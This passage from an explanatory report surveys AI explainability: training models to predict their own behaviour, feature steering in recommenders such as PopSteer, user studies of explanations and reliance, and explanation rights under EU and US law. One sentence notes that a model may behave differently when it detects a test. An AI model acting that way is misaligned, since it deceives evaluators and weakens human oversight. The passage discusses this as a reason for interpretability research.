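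### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as training data for two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. They gave each model its own transcripts, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answers. Both models became better at predicting the effects of edits in investigations outside the training data, including some with prompts from a different source. They also became better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change an answer, although the training data contained no planted hints.

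Such training could make a chatbot's statements about itself more useful to someone who asks whether a particular fact mattered. But the model may not be inspecting its own mechanism. It might learn general patterns in how language models respond to edits, as an outside observer could, and the researchers do not claim that it introspects. Users who don't know which fact to ask about need free-form explanations of the model's behaviour, and training the models to write these gave weaker and mixed results. The woman with the sore back, for example, wouldn't know to ask about her blood pressure tablets unless she already suspected that they might change the advice.

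### Adjusting a recommender's features

Researchers who study recommenders have mostly used features to change recommendations, not to predict them. Spišák and colleagues treat the features of a sparse autoencoder as "knobs" that a user or an editor could turn. They worked with two large public datasets of films and songs, and tested the knobs on the films. To strengthen one feature, they scale the user's activations so that they add up to 1, then calculate

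new activations = (1 − α) × old activations + α × chosen feature

where α is the strength of the change. Suppose a user of the invented film service has activations of 0.6 for space adventure, 0.3 for courtroom drama and 0.1 for heist. Turning up heist with α = 0.15 changes these to 0.51, 0.255 and 0.235. The service would recommend more heist films but still take account of the user's other tastes.

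In one of their examples, a user had watched 33 films, and the original recommendations were mostly classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. Strengthening a feature associated with love stories brought up *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which fit the user's existing tastes. The researchers then tested the method on many users and measured how well the recommendations matched films they had held back. With mild steering of one recommender, the lists moved towards the chosen theme and remained relevant. In another recommender, MultVAE, strengthening the most representative feature for a theme did not work, and choosing the feature differently only partly solved the problem.

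The test somewhat favoured the method because, for each user, the researchers chose a theme that was unusually common among the held-back films. This is a reasonable substitute for a user who knows what they want to watch, but a service would not know the theme in advance. The researchers also did not compare the method with adding a bonus to every film tagged with that theme in the catalogue. They argue that existing methods of this kind depend too much on the original ranking, but the experiment doesn't show that adjusting features works better.

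Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, do compare their method with simpler ones. They want to reduce *popularity bias*, which occurs when a few popular items get most of the recommendations and the rest rarely appear. Their method, PopSteer, works on a transformer recommender with a sparse autoencoder attached. They create artificial users who have chosen only popular items and others who have chosen only unpopular ones, and calculate for each feature

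d = (average activation for popular-only users − average for unpopular-only users) ÷ typical spread

If a feature averages 0.9 for popular-only users and 0.5 for unpopular-only users, with a spread of 0.2, then *d* is 2. PopSteer lowers features with a positive *d* and raises those with a negative *d*, and it makes the biggest changes to the features with the largest differences.

They measured how evenly the recommender distributed its recommendations with the *Gini index*, which is 0 if every item appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly all the recommendations. Four films recommended 37, 1, 1 and 1 times would have an index of 0.675. As a control, they added random noise to the features. The table gives their results from adjusting all 4,096 features, using film ratings from MovieLens and music listening data from Last.fm.

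| Dataset | Version | Ranking quality | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | No adjustment | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| MovieLens 1M | PopSteer | 0.111 | 0.668 |
| MovieLens 1M | Random noise | 0.111 | 0.739 |
| Last.fm | No adjustment | 0.625 | 0.586 |
| Last.fm | PopSteer | 0.604 | 0.483 |
| Last.fm | Random noise | 0.602 | 0.588 |

PopSteer reduced ranking quality by about 5% on MovieLens and 3% on Last.fm. Random noise reduced it by a similar amount but hardly changed the Gini index, so the direction of the adjustments mattered.

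A service can also reduce popularity bias without an autoencoder. One of the simpler methods divides each score by a number that grows with the item's popularity:

new score = score ÷ (1 + αρ)

Here ρ is the item's popularity as a fraction of the most popular item's. In the invented film service, A scored 0.74 and C scored 0.72. If A is the most popular film, C is half as popular and α is 0.1, then A's score falls to 0.74 ÷ 1.10 = 0.673 and C's to 0.72 ÷ 1.05 = 0.686. C now ranks first without anyone having looked inside the recommender.

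On MovieLens, this formula and two other methods did about as well as PopSteer when ranking quality stayed close to its original level. PopSteer did better when the researchers accepted some loss of quality for a more even distribution. In *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) compared a revised PopSteer with five other methods and a random baseline on ratings of films, beers and restaurants. PopSteer offered the best compromise for films and beers. For restaurants, the simple formula and one other method spread recommendations more evenly but lost more ranking quality. PopSteer was ahead where the loss was small, and it could improve the original ranking by about 2.5%.

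In another control, the researchers made the same adjustments to randomly chosen features. With a moderate threshold for selecting features, the Gini index for films (lower is better) was 0.670 with PopSteer and 0.744 with the control. For restaurants, it was 0.814 and 0.827. With the strictest threshold, the random features did slightly better for restaurants, at 0.8232 against PopSteer's 0.8245, although the paper describes PopSteer as better on all three datasets. The features PopSteer selects clearly matter for films and beers, but the evidence for restaurants is weak. The researchers used only past data, so the results don't show whether real users would like the new recommendations.

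### Describing, predicting and changing

An accurate description of an internal state may not help anyone predict or change what a system does. Suppose researchers apply an NLA to the chatbot's advice about ibuprofen, and the description mentions a healthy adult who takes no other medicines. The description may be right about the activation, yet the chatbot might give the same advice to someone with high blood pressure because short courses were often described as safe in its training data. To find out, the researchers would have to add blood pressure tablets to the question and run the model again.

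The company could also correct the advice without finding out what caused it. It might strengthen a feature for drug interactions, or instruct the chatbot to ask about other medicines, and then check the new answers. Better answers would show that the correction works, but something else might have caused the original advice. Likewise, PopSteer and the simple formula can both make a list of films less dominated by popular ones, but a viewer couldn't learn from either why a particular film appeared.

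When experts have a specific suspicion and can rerun the system, they should usually test its behaviour first. Karvonen and colleagues say a complete CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars. Reading activations is more promising when experts don't know what to test, as when Claude replied in Russian, or when a model may behave differently because it detects a test. A description of the activations can then suggest what to investigate, but users benefit only if someone confirms the cause and corrects the system.

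## Whether explanations help ordinary users, and whether they want them

An accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. She may not notice it, may misread it, or may understand it and make the same choice she would have made without it. Researchers study whether explanations help by showing them to some people and withholding them from others. Their conclusions depend a good deal on what they measure.

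### What counts as help

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask people whether they like the explanation | Whether it told them anything |
| Trust | Ask whether they would rely on the system | Whether the system deserves it |
| Felt understanding | Ask whether they understand the system | Whether they are right |
| Tested understanding | Ask questions about the system that have correct answers | Whether they ever use the knowledge |
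| Better decisions | Compare what people chose with how it turned out | Which part of the explanation helped |
| Appropriate reliance | Count how often people accept right and wrong outputs | How much effort the checking took |

Satisfaction, trust and felt understanding are opinions, and a company can raise all three with a false explanation. They are also the easiest outcomes to measure, since a few survey questions are enough. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations generally improved people's subjective understanding but had inconsistent effects on trust and usability (cited in Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025, *From latent factors to language*).

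### Liking the explanation and choosing well

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, found a simple way to measure whether an explanation helps people judge an item. Their participants rated a recommended book after seeing only the explanation, and rated it again after reading about the book itself. The difference shows how far the explanation misled them:

error = rating from the explanation − rating after learning about the book

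If someone rates a book 4 out of 5 based on the explanation for recommending it and 3 after reading about it, the error is +1. The explanation made the book look better than it was, which might please a bookshop. Explanations based on how similar readers had rated the book led people to overestimate it. People judged books more accurately when explanations listed words from the book's description or showed which of their own earlier ratings had most influenced the recommendation. People gave the second rating without reading the book itself, so it did not capture some of the remaining errors.

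In Tintarev and Masthoff's 2012 experiments, people liked tailored film explanations but made worse decisions with them. This may be because a remark about a person's favourite genre distracts them from duller but more informative facts, such as a poor average rating.

Users can form an impression of how transparent a recommender is without reading any explanation. *What Are We Optimizing For?* (2024) asked people to evaluate film recommenders built with deep learning, and found that too little variety and too many surprises made the systems seem less transparent. A service could therefore improve its transparency score by recommending more predictable films, without users learning anything more about how it works.

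### What people learn about a recommender

Some researchers also test what people have understood. Wang's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Is explanation the cure?* (2026), reports two experiments that measured how well people felt they understood, how well they understood when tested, their trust, and their general attitude to the system.

The first was a laboratory experiment with a film recommender. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026), a journal article on the same experiment, gives the number of participants as 277. Some read a local explanation, about the particular film, and others read a global one, about the system. A third set read a joint explanation, which described how AI compares films with the user's profile and then gave the film's match as 75%. Half of the explanations were illustrated. With a control group that received no explanation, there were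 seven groups of about 40 people each.

People given the joint explanations felt they understood the most and also scored highest when tested. Local and global explanations did about equally well, although a small difference could easily go undetected with groups of this size. Trust and attitude also improved modestly, but only when the joint explanation was plain text without illustrations. Wang suggests that poorly matched pictures make people work harder for the same information.

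An eye tracker recorded how long people looked at each explanation. They looked longer at the joint ones, and those who looked longer understood more but did not trust the system more. Wang treats attention as the way explanations lead to understanding. This is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the experimenters randomly assigned the explanations but not how long people looked at them. A curious participant may both read for longer and score better. Joint explanations also contain more text, which takes longer to read.

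The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to a broader public. Wang compared a joint, text-only explanation of news recommendations with no explanation, online, in a quota sample of the Dutch population. On average, people who received the explanation again understood the system better, but the gains went mainly to those who already knew more about AI, were more skilled at using it and viewed it more positively. Less competent users generally showed no comparable gain in understanding, and their trust and attitudes changed very little.

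An average can hide this. Suppose competent users score 6 out of 10 without an explanation and 8 with one, while less competent users score 4 either way. If the groups are the same size, the average rises from 5 to 6 and the explanation looks successful, even though the gap between the groups has doubled from 2 points to 4. In the thesis's representative survey of the Netherlands, the people with the least AI knowledge and skill were typically older and less educated. They are among the people regulators most want explanations to protect.

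Less competent users may have gained little from the news explanation because of its wording, rather than because explanations in general don't help them. This is plausible if the wording was similar to that of the joint film explanation in the first experiment. There, people first read that "AI algorithms" had compared the film with their "profile data", which requires a rough idea of what those are. "Because you watched X1" requires no such knowledge. The experiment compared one kind of explanation with none, so it can't show whether the wording was the problem. Wang recommends layered explanations with optional detail, and better education about AI, but neither experiment tested these remedies.

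An exploratory analysis suggested that the explanation improved people's tested understanding, which made them feel that they understood, which raised their trust. If this is right, a company that wants trust has a reason to give explanations that people understand. But a statistical analysis of one experiment is weak evidence that the effects occurred in this order. People who already like a system may pay more attention to how it works, and so understand it better.

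The best kind of explanation also depends on the task. In *Exploring the role of local and global explanations in recommender systems*, a controlled study, 30 participants used a system that recommends research papers. Having both local and global explanations seemed to help them most in working out how to improve their recommendations. A global explanation alone seemed better for quickly spotting papers that the system had wrongly included or left out. The study was small, and people who use such a system are hardly typical of the public, but the results make sense. Someone who wants to change a feed needs to know both the rule and how it applied to them, while a separate reason under every item may only slow down someone looking for mistakes.

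### A truthful reason that people rated lower

Manderlier and colleagues tested whether people prefer reasons that reflect the mechanism. They used a film recommender that is readable by design. It describes every user as a mixture of five types, and each type has its own predicted rating, from 1 to 5, for every film:

predicted rating = sum over types of (user's share of the type × the type's rating of the film)

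The researchers had a language model name each type based on its ratings. The "Thought Provoker" likes *Parasite* and *Fight Club*, while the "Dark Explorer" likes *Joker* and *Pulp Fiction*. Suppose a user is 50% Thought Provoker, 30% Dark Explorer and 20% "Epic Enthusiast", and these types would rate a film 4.6, 4.2 and 3.5, respectively. The user's predicted rating is 2.30 + 1.26 + 0.70 = 4.26, and the user can see that more than half of it comes from the first type.

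The same language model then wrote three kinds of explanation. One used the types and their weights, another used the titles of films the person had rated highly, and the third combined both. A fourth group of participants received only the film and its synopsis. In all, 326 students and staff at a French-speaking Belgian university each judged three recommendations.

People who read the history-based reasons agreed more strongly that they understood why the system had recommended the film, and even broadly how the system works. Manderlier and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because the recommender doesn't directly compare a new film with films the user liked before. Participants found the combined reasons the least satisfying, and some could not see what the films mentioned in them had in common.

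Every difference in the study was small or negligible as measured by *Cliff's delta*. To calculate delta, each person in one group is paired with each person in the other. Delta is the share of pairs in which the person from the first group gave the higher rating, minus the share in which they gave the lower one. If their rating is higher in 35% of pairs, lower in 25% and equal in the rest, delta is 0.10. The two differences in felt transparency only just reached statistical significance, with *p*-values of 0.037 and 0.044.

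The comparison is also limited evidence about truthful explanations. The researchers had instructed the language model not to mention the weights, to sound engaging and to spark curiosity. One resulting "model-based" reason recommends *Forrest Gump* for its epic and emotional story, which doesn't reveal that the system sorts people into types. The history-based reasons had some connection with the mechanism, because the recommender works out a user's mixture from the films they have rated, but the language model had no information about which ratings had mattered most. The system also drew its three recommendations partly at random from up to 20 films with high predicted ratings. The instructions for all three kinds of reason left this out, so no participant could have fully understood why a film appeared.

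The study shows that familiar titles can make people feel informed about a system when they have learned almost nothing about it. A company that chose its explanations by asking users "Did this help you understand?" would pick the reasons with familiar titles and might never discover how little users had learned.

Explanations also made no detectable difference to how much people expected to like the films. The group without explanations rated its recommendations about as highly as the other three groups. Participants tended to agree that a reason made them more likely to watch a film, but the researchers did not check whether they watched any. Manderlier and colleagues note that titles, synopses and posters already tell people a lot about a film, and that explanations may matter more for jobs or medical decisions.

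### Explanations nobody notices

Participants in an experiment usually know that researchers want their opinion of the text on the screen, but at home they may skip it. In *f-RecX*, Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2025) asked 19 workshop participants without expertise to find the explanation in interfaces they knew. Only 66% identified it correctly, and one of the 19 (5%) fully recognised the one on Netflix.

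The researchers conclude that one in three explanations in commercial recommenders goes unread. This is a large claim if it comes from such a small workshop. Someone who can't pick out an explanation on request may still have read it, absorbing "because you watched X1" without thinking of it as an explanation. But the finding agrees with earlier research that Wang reviews, in which users often ignored explanations or misremembered having seen them.

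Al-Hazwani and colleagues then asked people to compare designs for a film service. Participants preferred explanations of about 20 words, in large type, above the list of recommendations, and nobody chose a full paragraph. They were only judging designs, so the study doesn't show that people would read such explanations regularly. The preference for short explanations also points to a conflict with Wang's results. The joint explanations that people understood best have to include two kinds of information, and even the shortened example in the thesis is about 25 words long.

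Users also have to click to read a "Why am I seeing this?" panel. If people overlook text that is already on the screen, platforms can't assume that an optional panel informs most users. A panel that few people open may still be worth having. Andreou and colleagues could compare Facebook's reasons with how ads were actually targeted only because Facebook displayed reasons that a browser extension could collect, and those ads also reached many people who never opened the panel.

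### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

People lose little by ignoring the reason given for a film recommendation. With a chatbot, believing the explanation is a greater danger than ignoring it. An explanation helps only if it makes people more willing to accept right answers than wrong ones.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When a user rejects its answer, she works out her own and gets it right half the time.

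| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 15 | 24 |
| Her own answers that are right | 17.5 | 8 |
| Total right | 67.5 | 68 |

With explanations, she accepts 84 answers instead of 65, and she would probably say in a survey that she trusts the chatbot more. But she ends up with almost the same number of right answers, and she believes nine more wrong ones. If a wrong answer about medicines is worse than having to look something up, the explanations have harmed her.

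In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, then ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants. The explanations they studied were supporting details that a chatbot gives for its answer, not an account of how it computed the answer. These explanations made people rely more on the chatbot both when it was right and when it was wrong.

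Providing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, and so did inconsistencies within the explanation, as when a chatbot calculates that one phone contract costs £204 and another £192, then calls the first one cheaper. Both give the reader something to check. Sources are more dependable, provided that they exist and support the answer, because no one would add contradictions on purpose and a more fluent chatbot might make the same mistake without visibly contradicting itself.

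People also seem to treat length as a sign of quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

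The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. When the probability was low, for example, an explanation might begin with a statement of uncertainty. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a rare case in which a number from inside a model has been shown to help people who know nothing about its internals. It is only a modest success for interpretability, because it required no understanding of how the model arrived at the number. The method also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If a chatbot assigns the same probability to its good and bad advice about ibuprofen, wording based on that probability will not help the woman with the sore back.

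Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and make fewer mistakes on questions like these. People therefore see fewer wrong answers, but they may also check answers less often, which could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people judge a system better when they can see the mechanism itself. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The models made identical predictions, but they used either few inputs or many, and participants saw either the formula or a black box.

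Participants who saw a clear formula with few inputs were better at predicting the model's output, so they understood something about how it worked. But they did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. For instance, someone busy multiplying the number of bathrooms by its weight may not notice that the flat is unusual in some other way.

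These findings are evidence against Rudin's proposal to use readable models in high-stakes decisions, but they don't refute it. The people it would mainly help include judges and engineers, who can study one formula for months, while these participants saw theirs in an online experiment. The findings are stronger evidence against the idea that ordinary people will supervise a system if a company merely shows them how it works.

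### What people say they want

An explanation may be worth providing because people want it, even if it doesn't improve their decisions. *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of this with 2,475 participants. The participants, who were not experts, viewed interpretable AI favourably across many applications, whether or not the system acted on its own and however accurate it was. They thought interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or when a system distributed something scarce.

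But when participants had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they tended to choose accuracy. This preference was strongest when stakes were high and resources were scarce, the same conditions that made interpretability seem important. For example, a person may well want a transplant decision explained but care more that it is correct.

Nussberger and colleagues describe the problem as AI that is hard to interpret "for end-users and engineers alike". This combines giving users reasons they can use with understanding how the system works, so we can't tell from the main finding which of the two the public would give up for accuracy. Someone might gladly do without a personal explanation but object to a system that no engineer understands.

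People who discuss particular cases at length don't always put accuracy first. For *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues convened two British citizens' juries of 18 people, who deliberated for five days. Jurors weighed accuracy against explainability, meaning whether a system could explain its decision. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explainability as much as accuracy or more for recruitment and criminal justice.

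Thirty-six people can't represent a country, but the distinction they drew is sensible. A stroke patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right, and can usually find out later whether it was. A rejected job applicant may never learn whether the decision was accurate, since nobody observes how well she would have done the job. The reason for the rejection may be all she has for judging whether the employer treated her fairly, or for doing better next time. High stakes alone therefore don't determine whether people prefer accuracy or an explanation.

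In *What Are We Optimizing For?*, film viewers' comments also indicated that accurate recommendations needed at least one other quality to give a good experience, and the researchers add that demands for transparency and trust can't be neglected. Yet hardly anyone in the workshop recognised Netflix's explanation. Perhaps people say they value transparency because it sounds like the right answer. But they may also sincerely want explanations to be available without wanting to read them every day, just as most people want a phone contract but consult it only when the bill looks wrong.

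If so, counting how often people open an explanation panel in ordinary use underestimates its value to them. A better test would be to observe people after a refusal, a suspicious advertisement or bad advice, and record whether they looked for the reason, understood it and managed to act on it.

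## What laws and platforms give people

People may have a legal right to know why they were refused something or shown a suspicious advertisement. Laws can also give them access to a system's mechanism, or control over what the system does next. The main European and American rules mostly give ordinary people reasons and some control, and reserve access to the mechanism for regulators and courts.

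### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, applied for a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. She invoked the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

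The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which hardly explained the refusal. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose

- the data about CK that it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value it had given her for each factor, and
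- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, and a company can't use the complexity of the computation as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the Court, adds that people must be able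 to understand both which data a company used and how it used them.

The hypothetical lender that sent a man its formula and his three values would probably fail this test, because the man could not understand them. Telling him "You would have qualified with £270 less on your card" would come much closer to passing. The judgment does not stop a company from sending the formula as well, and someone who could ask a statistician about it might want it. But the official guidelines that the Court cites do not require companies to disclose the full algorithm.

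The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. If the Vienna court confirms that CK's real profile differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. TikTok showed the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to an account that had never commented. That explanation would fail the same requirement if the requirement covered video feeds.

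A counterfactual explanation may still give people little they can change. If CK learned that she would have got the contract had she been ten years older, she could not change her age, but she could argue that the company had treated her unfairly. The Court and Vredenburgh both consider helping people contest decisions the main purpose of the right, because people can't do so effectively without knowing the reasons.

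It is less clear how CK would find out whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify it. The Court of Justice replied only that a separate right of access lets her check the data that went in. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges ruled that an Austrian law that generally put trade secrets first could not apply here. An official may therefore see the formula and notice that it doesn't match the explanation, which is all CK sees.

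### A right with an uncertain start

The GDPR right does not apply when a recruiter reads a model's scores, thinks about them and rejects an applicant, because a person made the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It lets a person ask the organisation that used the AI system, not the developer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

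An organisation could often comply without interpreting its AI system. For example, it could state, "The system ranked 400 applications, and we read only the top 50." This explains the system's role, and a rejected applicant would learn from it that perhaps no human read her application. She might still need to know what lowered her rank, which the organisation may not be able to tell her.

The right covers only systems that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, including those for recruitment and credit scoring but not those for critical infrastructure. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. For this reason, an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. The consumer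 organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, is more hopeful. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must be good enough for consumers to challenge decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing.

In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus amended the Act, postponing the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement applies only to three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so it still applies from 2 August 2026.

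Formally, people can already use the right to an explanation under Article 86, but they may have trouble in practice because the rules for deciding whether a system counts as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle because it exempts organisations from the Act for high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Under a literal reading, a bank that has used the same credit model since 2025 would not have to explain its decisions to applicants under Article 86 until it significantly redesigned the model after December 2027. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Courts could read these provisions more generously, since the EU did not postpone Article 86 itself.

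### The principal reasons for refusing credit

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that it followed its internal standards. The rule applies whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decision, so it avoids the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticize.

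In their official commentary, the regulators ask for faithful reasons but not detailed ones. When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The regulators advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or how much longer it should have been.

Lenders can also choose how to select the principal reasons. One method that the commentary accepts is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For the man who scored 1.34 and needed 1.5, the calculation would be:

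| Factor | His points compared with the average applicant | Would the notice name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card balance | −1.08 | Yes |
| Years at his address | +0.20 | No |
| Recent applications for credit | +0.12 | No |

The notice would therefore mention only his card balance. That reason is true, but suppose his record again includes someone else's application, and removing it would get him the loan. The notice would not reveal the mistake, because even with it he has slightly fewer recent applications than average. To find it, he has to read his credit report, and American law entitles him to a free copy if the lender relied on the report. For correcting errors, access to the data can be more useful than a reason.

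### Feeds and advertisements

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) covers recommenders that make no such weighty decisions. Article 27 requires online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommenders, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This is a global explanation. The law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, concludes that platforms don't have to list every parameter or disclose the weights. A page stating that "watch history, location and popularity" determine the feed might satisfy Article 27, even though the same description could fit many other recommenders.

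Article 26 requires a local explanation for each advertisement. A user must be able to find out from the ad which main parameters the platform used to select her and, where possible, how to change them. The panels that Benzaamia and colleagues examined are the platforms' response to this duty.

Article 38 of the DSA gives users control by requiring the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* associates Article 27 with transparency and Article 38 with "controllability". A feed without profiling still uses an algorithm, but it might rank videos by date or by popularity in the user's country, which is easy to explain.

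Under Article 40 of the DSA, the European Commission and national regulators can order the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. These platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year, and researchers who meet certain conditions can apply for data. The results of a platform's own tests may be the most useful information, since they can show how a change in ranking affected people.

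The largest platforms have had to follow many of these rules since August 2023. Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* reported that they were already announcing changes that month. Enforcement on recommenders has been modest. In June 2025 the Commission made commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not over Articles 27 or 38.

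A private lawsuit more directly tested the right to a feed without profiling. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The option of another feed may be of little use if people have to keep choosing it again. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the other feed easy to select and to keep it selected for Dutch users. Meta said it would appeal.

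### What reaches a film or a chatbot's answer

| Rule | Who can claim | What they get | A film recommendation | A chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to a significant, fully automated decision | An explanation of the procedure applied to their data | No | Only if it amounts to such a decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the decision's main elements | No | Only in a listed use, such as recruitment |
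| US credit rule | Applicants whom a lender refuses | The principal reasons | No | Only if a lender uses it to refuse credit |
| DSA, Article 27 | Users of online platforms | The main parameters, in general terms | On platforms such as YouTube | Usually not |
| DSA, Article 38 | Users of the largest platforms and search engines | An option without profiling | On platforms such as YouTube | Only within a recommender on such a service |

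Even the "YouTube" entries leave out much of what people watch. The DSA defines an "online platform" as a service that stores and publishes material on behalf of its users. A subscription service that shows films it has licensed is not an online platform, so the invented film service would not have to publish its main parameters or offer a feed without profiling. Its customers could still request their personal data under the GDPR. The Court of Justice treats a company-generated credit profile as personal data, which suggests that customers could also request the tastes a film service has inferred.

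Chatbots fit the DSA even less well, because they write private answers instead of publishing users' posts. If a chatbot's search function counted as a very large search engine, Article 38 could apply to any recommender in it, since the wording in Prighter's *Recommender systems* includes such search engines. Article 27 would not apply, because it covers only platforms. The Omnibus lets the Commission supervise AI systems embedded in the largest platforms and search engines, but only officials can use this power. None of these rules entitles the woman with the sore back to a reason for the chatbot's advice about ibuprofen, and if she asks for one, no rule in the table requires it to be faithful.

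### X's code

X went further than any of these laws require when it published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, while it was still called Twitter. The code and the accompanying notes described a pipeline that picked about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then estimated how likely the user was to respond to each post in various ways, and the system combined the estimates:

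score = sum of (weight of a response × predicted probability of that response)

X also published the weights, which were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while another has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If only likes and replies are counted, the first post scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 and the second scores 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.415. The second post ranks higher although far fewer people would like it.

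Anyone could learn from this that the company had decided a reply was worth 27 likes, and could object that angry arguments also produce replies. Readers of the code also found labels that marked whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, who owned the company. The company's engineers said they used the labels only to gather statistics, and removed them. The disclosure revealed both choices because the engineers had written them down by hand.

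The code did not show why the network gave the second post a 3% chance of a reply. That depended on the network's learned parameters, which X did not release, or on user data, which it could hardly make public. Even publishing all 48 million parameters would not have made the network easier to understand.

In January 2026 X released the code for a new system, built around a transformer based on Grok, its sister company's language model. According to the accompanying notes, the engineers had removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules, and the transformer learned what was relevant from each user's history of likes, replies and other responses. The system still added up weighted predictions, with negative weights for responses such as blocking an author, but this time X withheld the values of the weights. Readers of the code could see that replies counted in a post's favour,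 but not how much they counted compared with likes.

The public therefore learned less from the second release about why posts appear, even though it covered the newer system. Whenever a company replaces written rules with learned ones, its code explains less of what the system does. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

Publishing the trained parameters would still let researchers run counterfactual tests on the model instead of reading it, but their findings would be out of date once X retrained it. For an ordinary user, the statement "replies count 27 times as much as likes" is more useful than the rest of the code.

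### Reasons compared with controls

Most large platforms offer some explanation through "Why am I seeing this?" panels, but audits have found these explanations incomplete and sometimes false. Many platforms also offer controls. YouTube users can delete videos from their history or switch the history off. TikTok users can reset their feeds. In December 2025, Instagram introduced a page, first in the United States, that lists the topics it has inferred a user likes in short videos and lets the user edit them. ChatGPT users can read and delete details it has saved about them.

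A person who can change a result may have little need to know the reason for it. If the film service offers a "never show this again" button, a user who dislikes film A can press it without knowing why A was ranked first. Someone who finds a whole feed depressing can reset it without learning which of 5,000 past clicks was responsible.

Controls that act on the inputs, by contrast, require people to know which input matters. The user whose label said "because you watched X1" could delete X1 and would still see A in first place. To use the history page effectively, this user would need a better explanation, such as "all three of your films led to this one".

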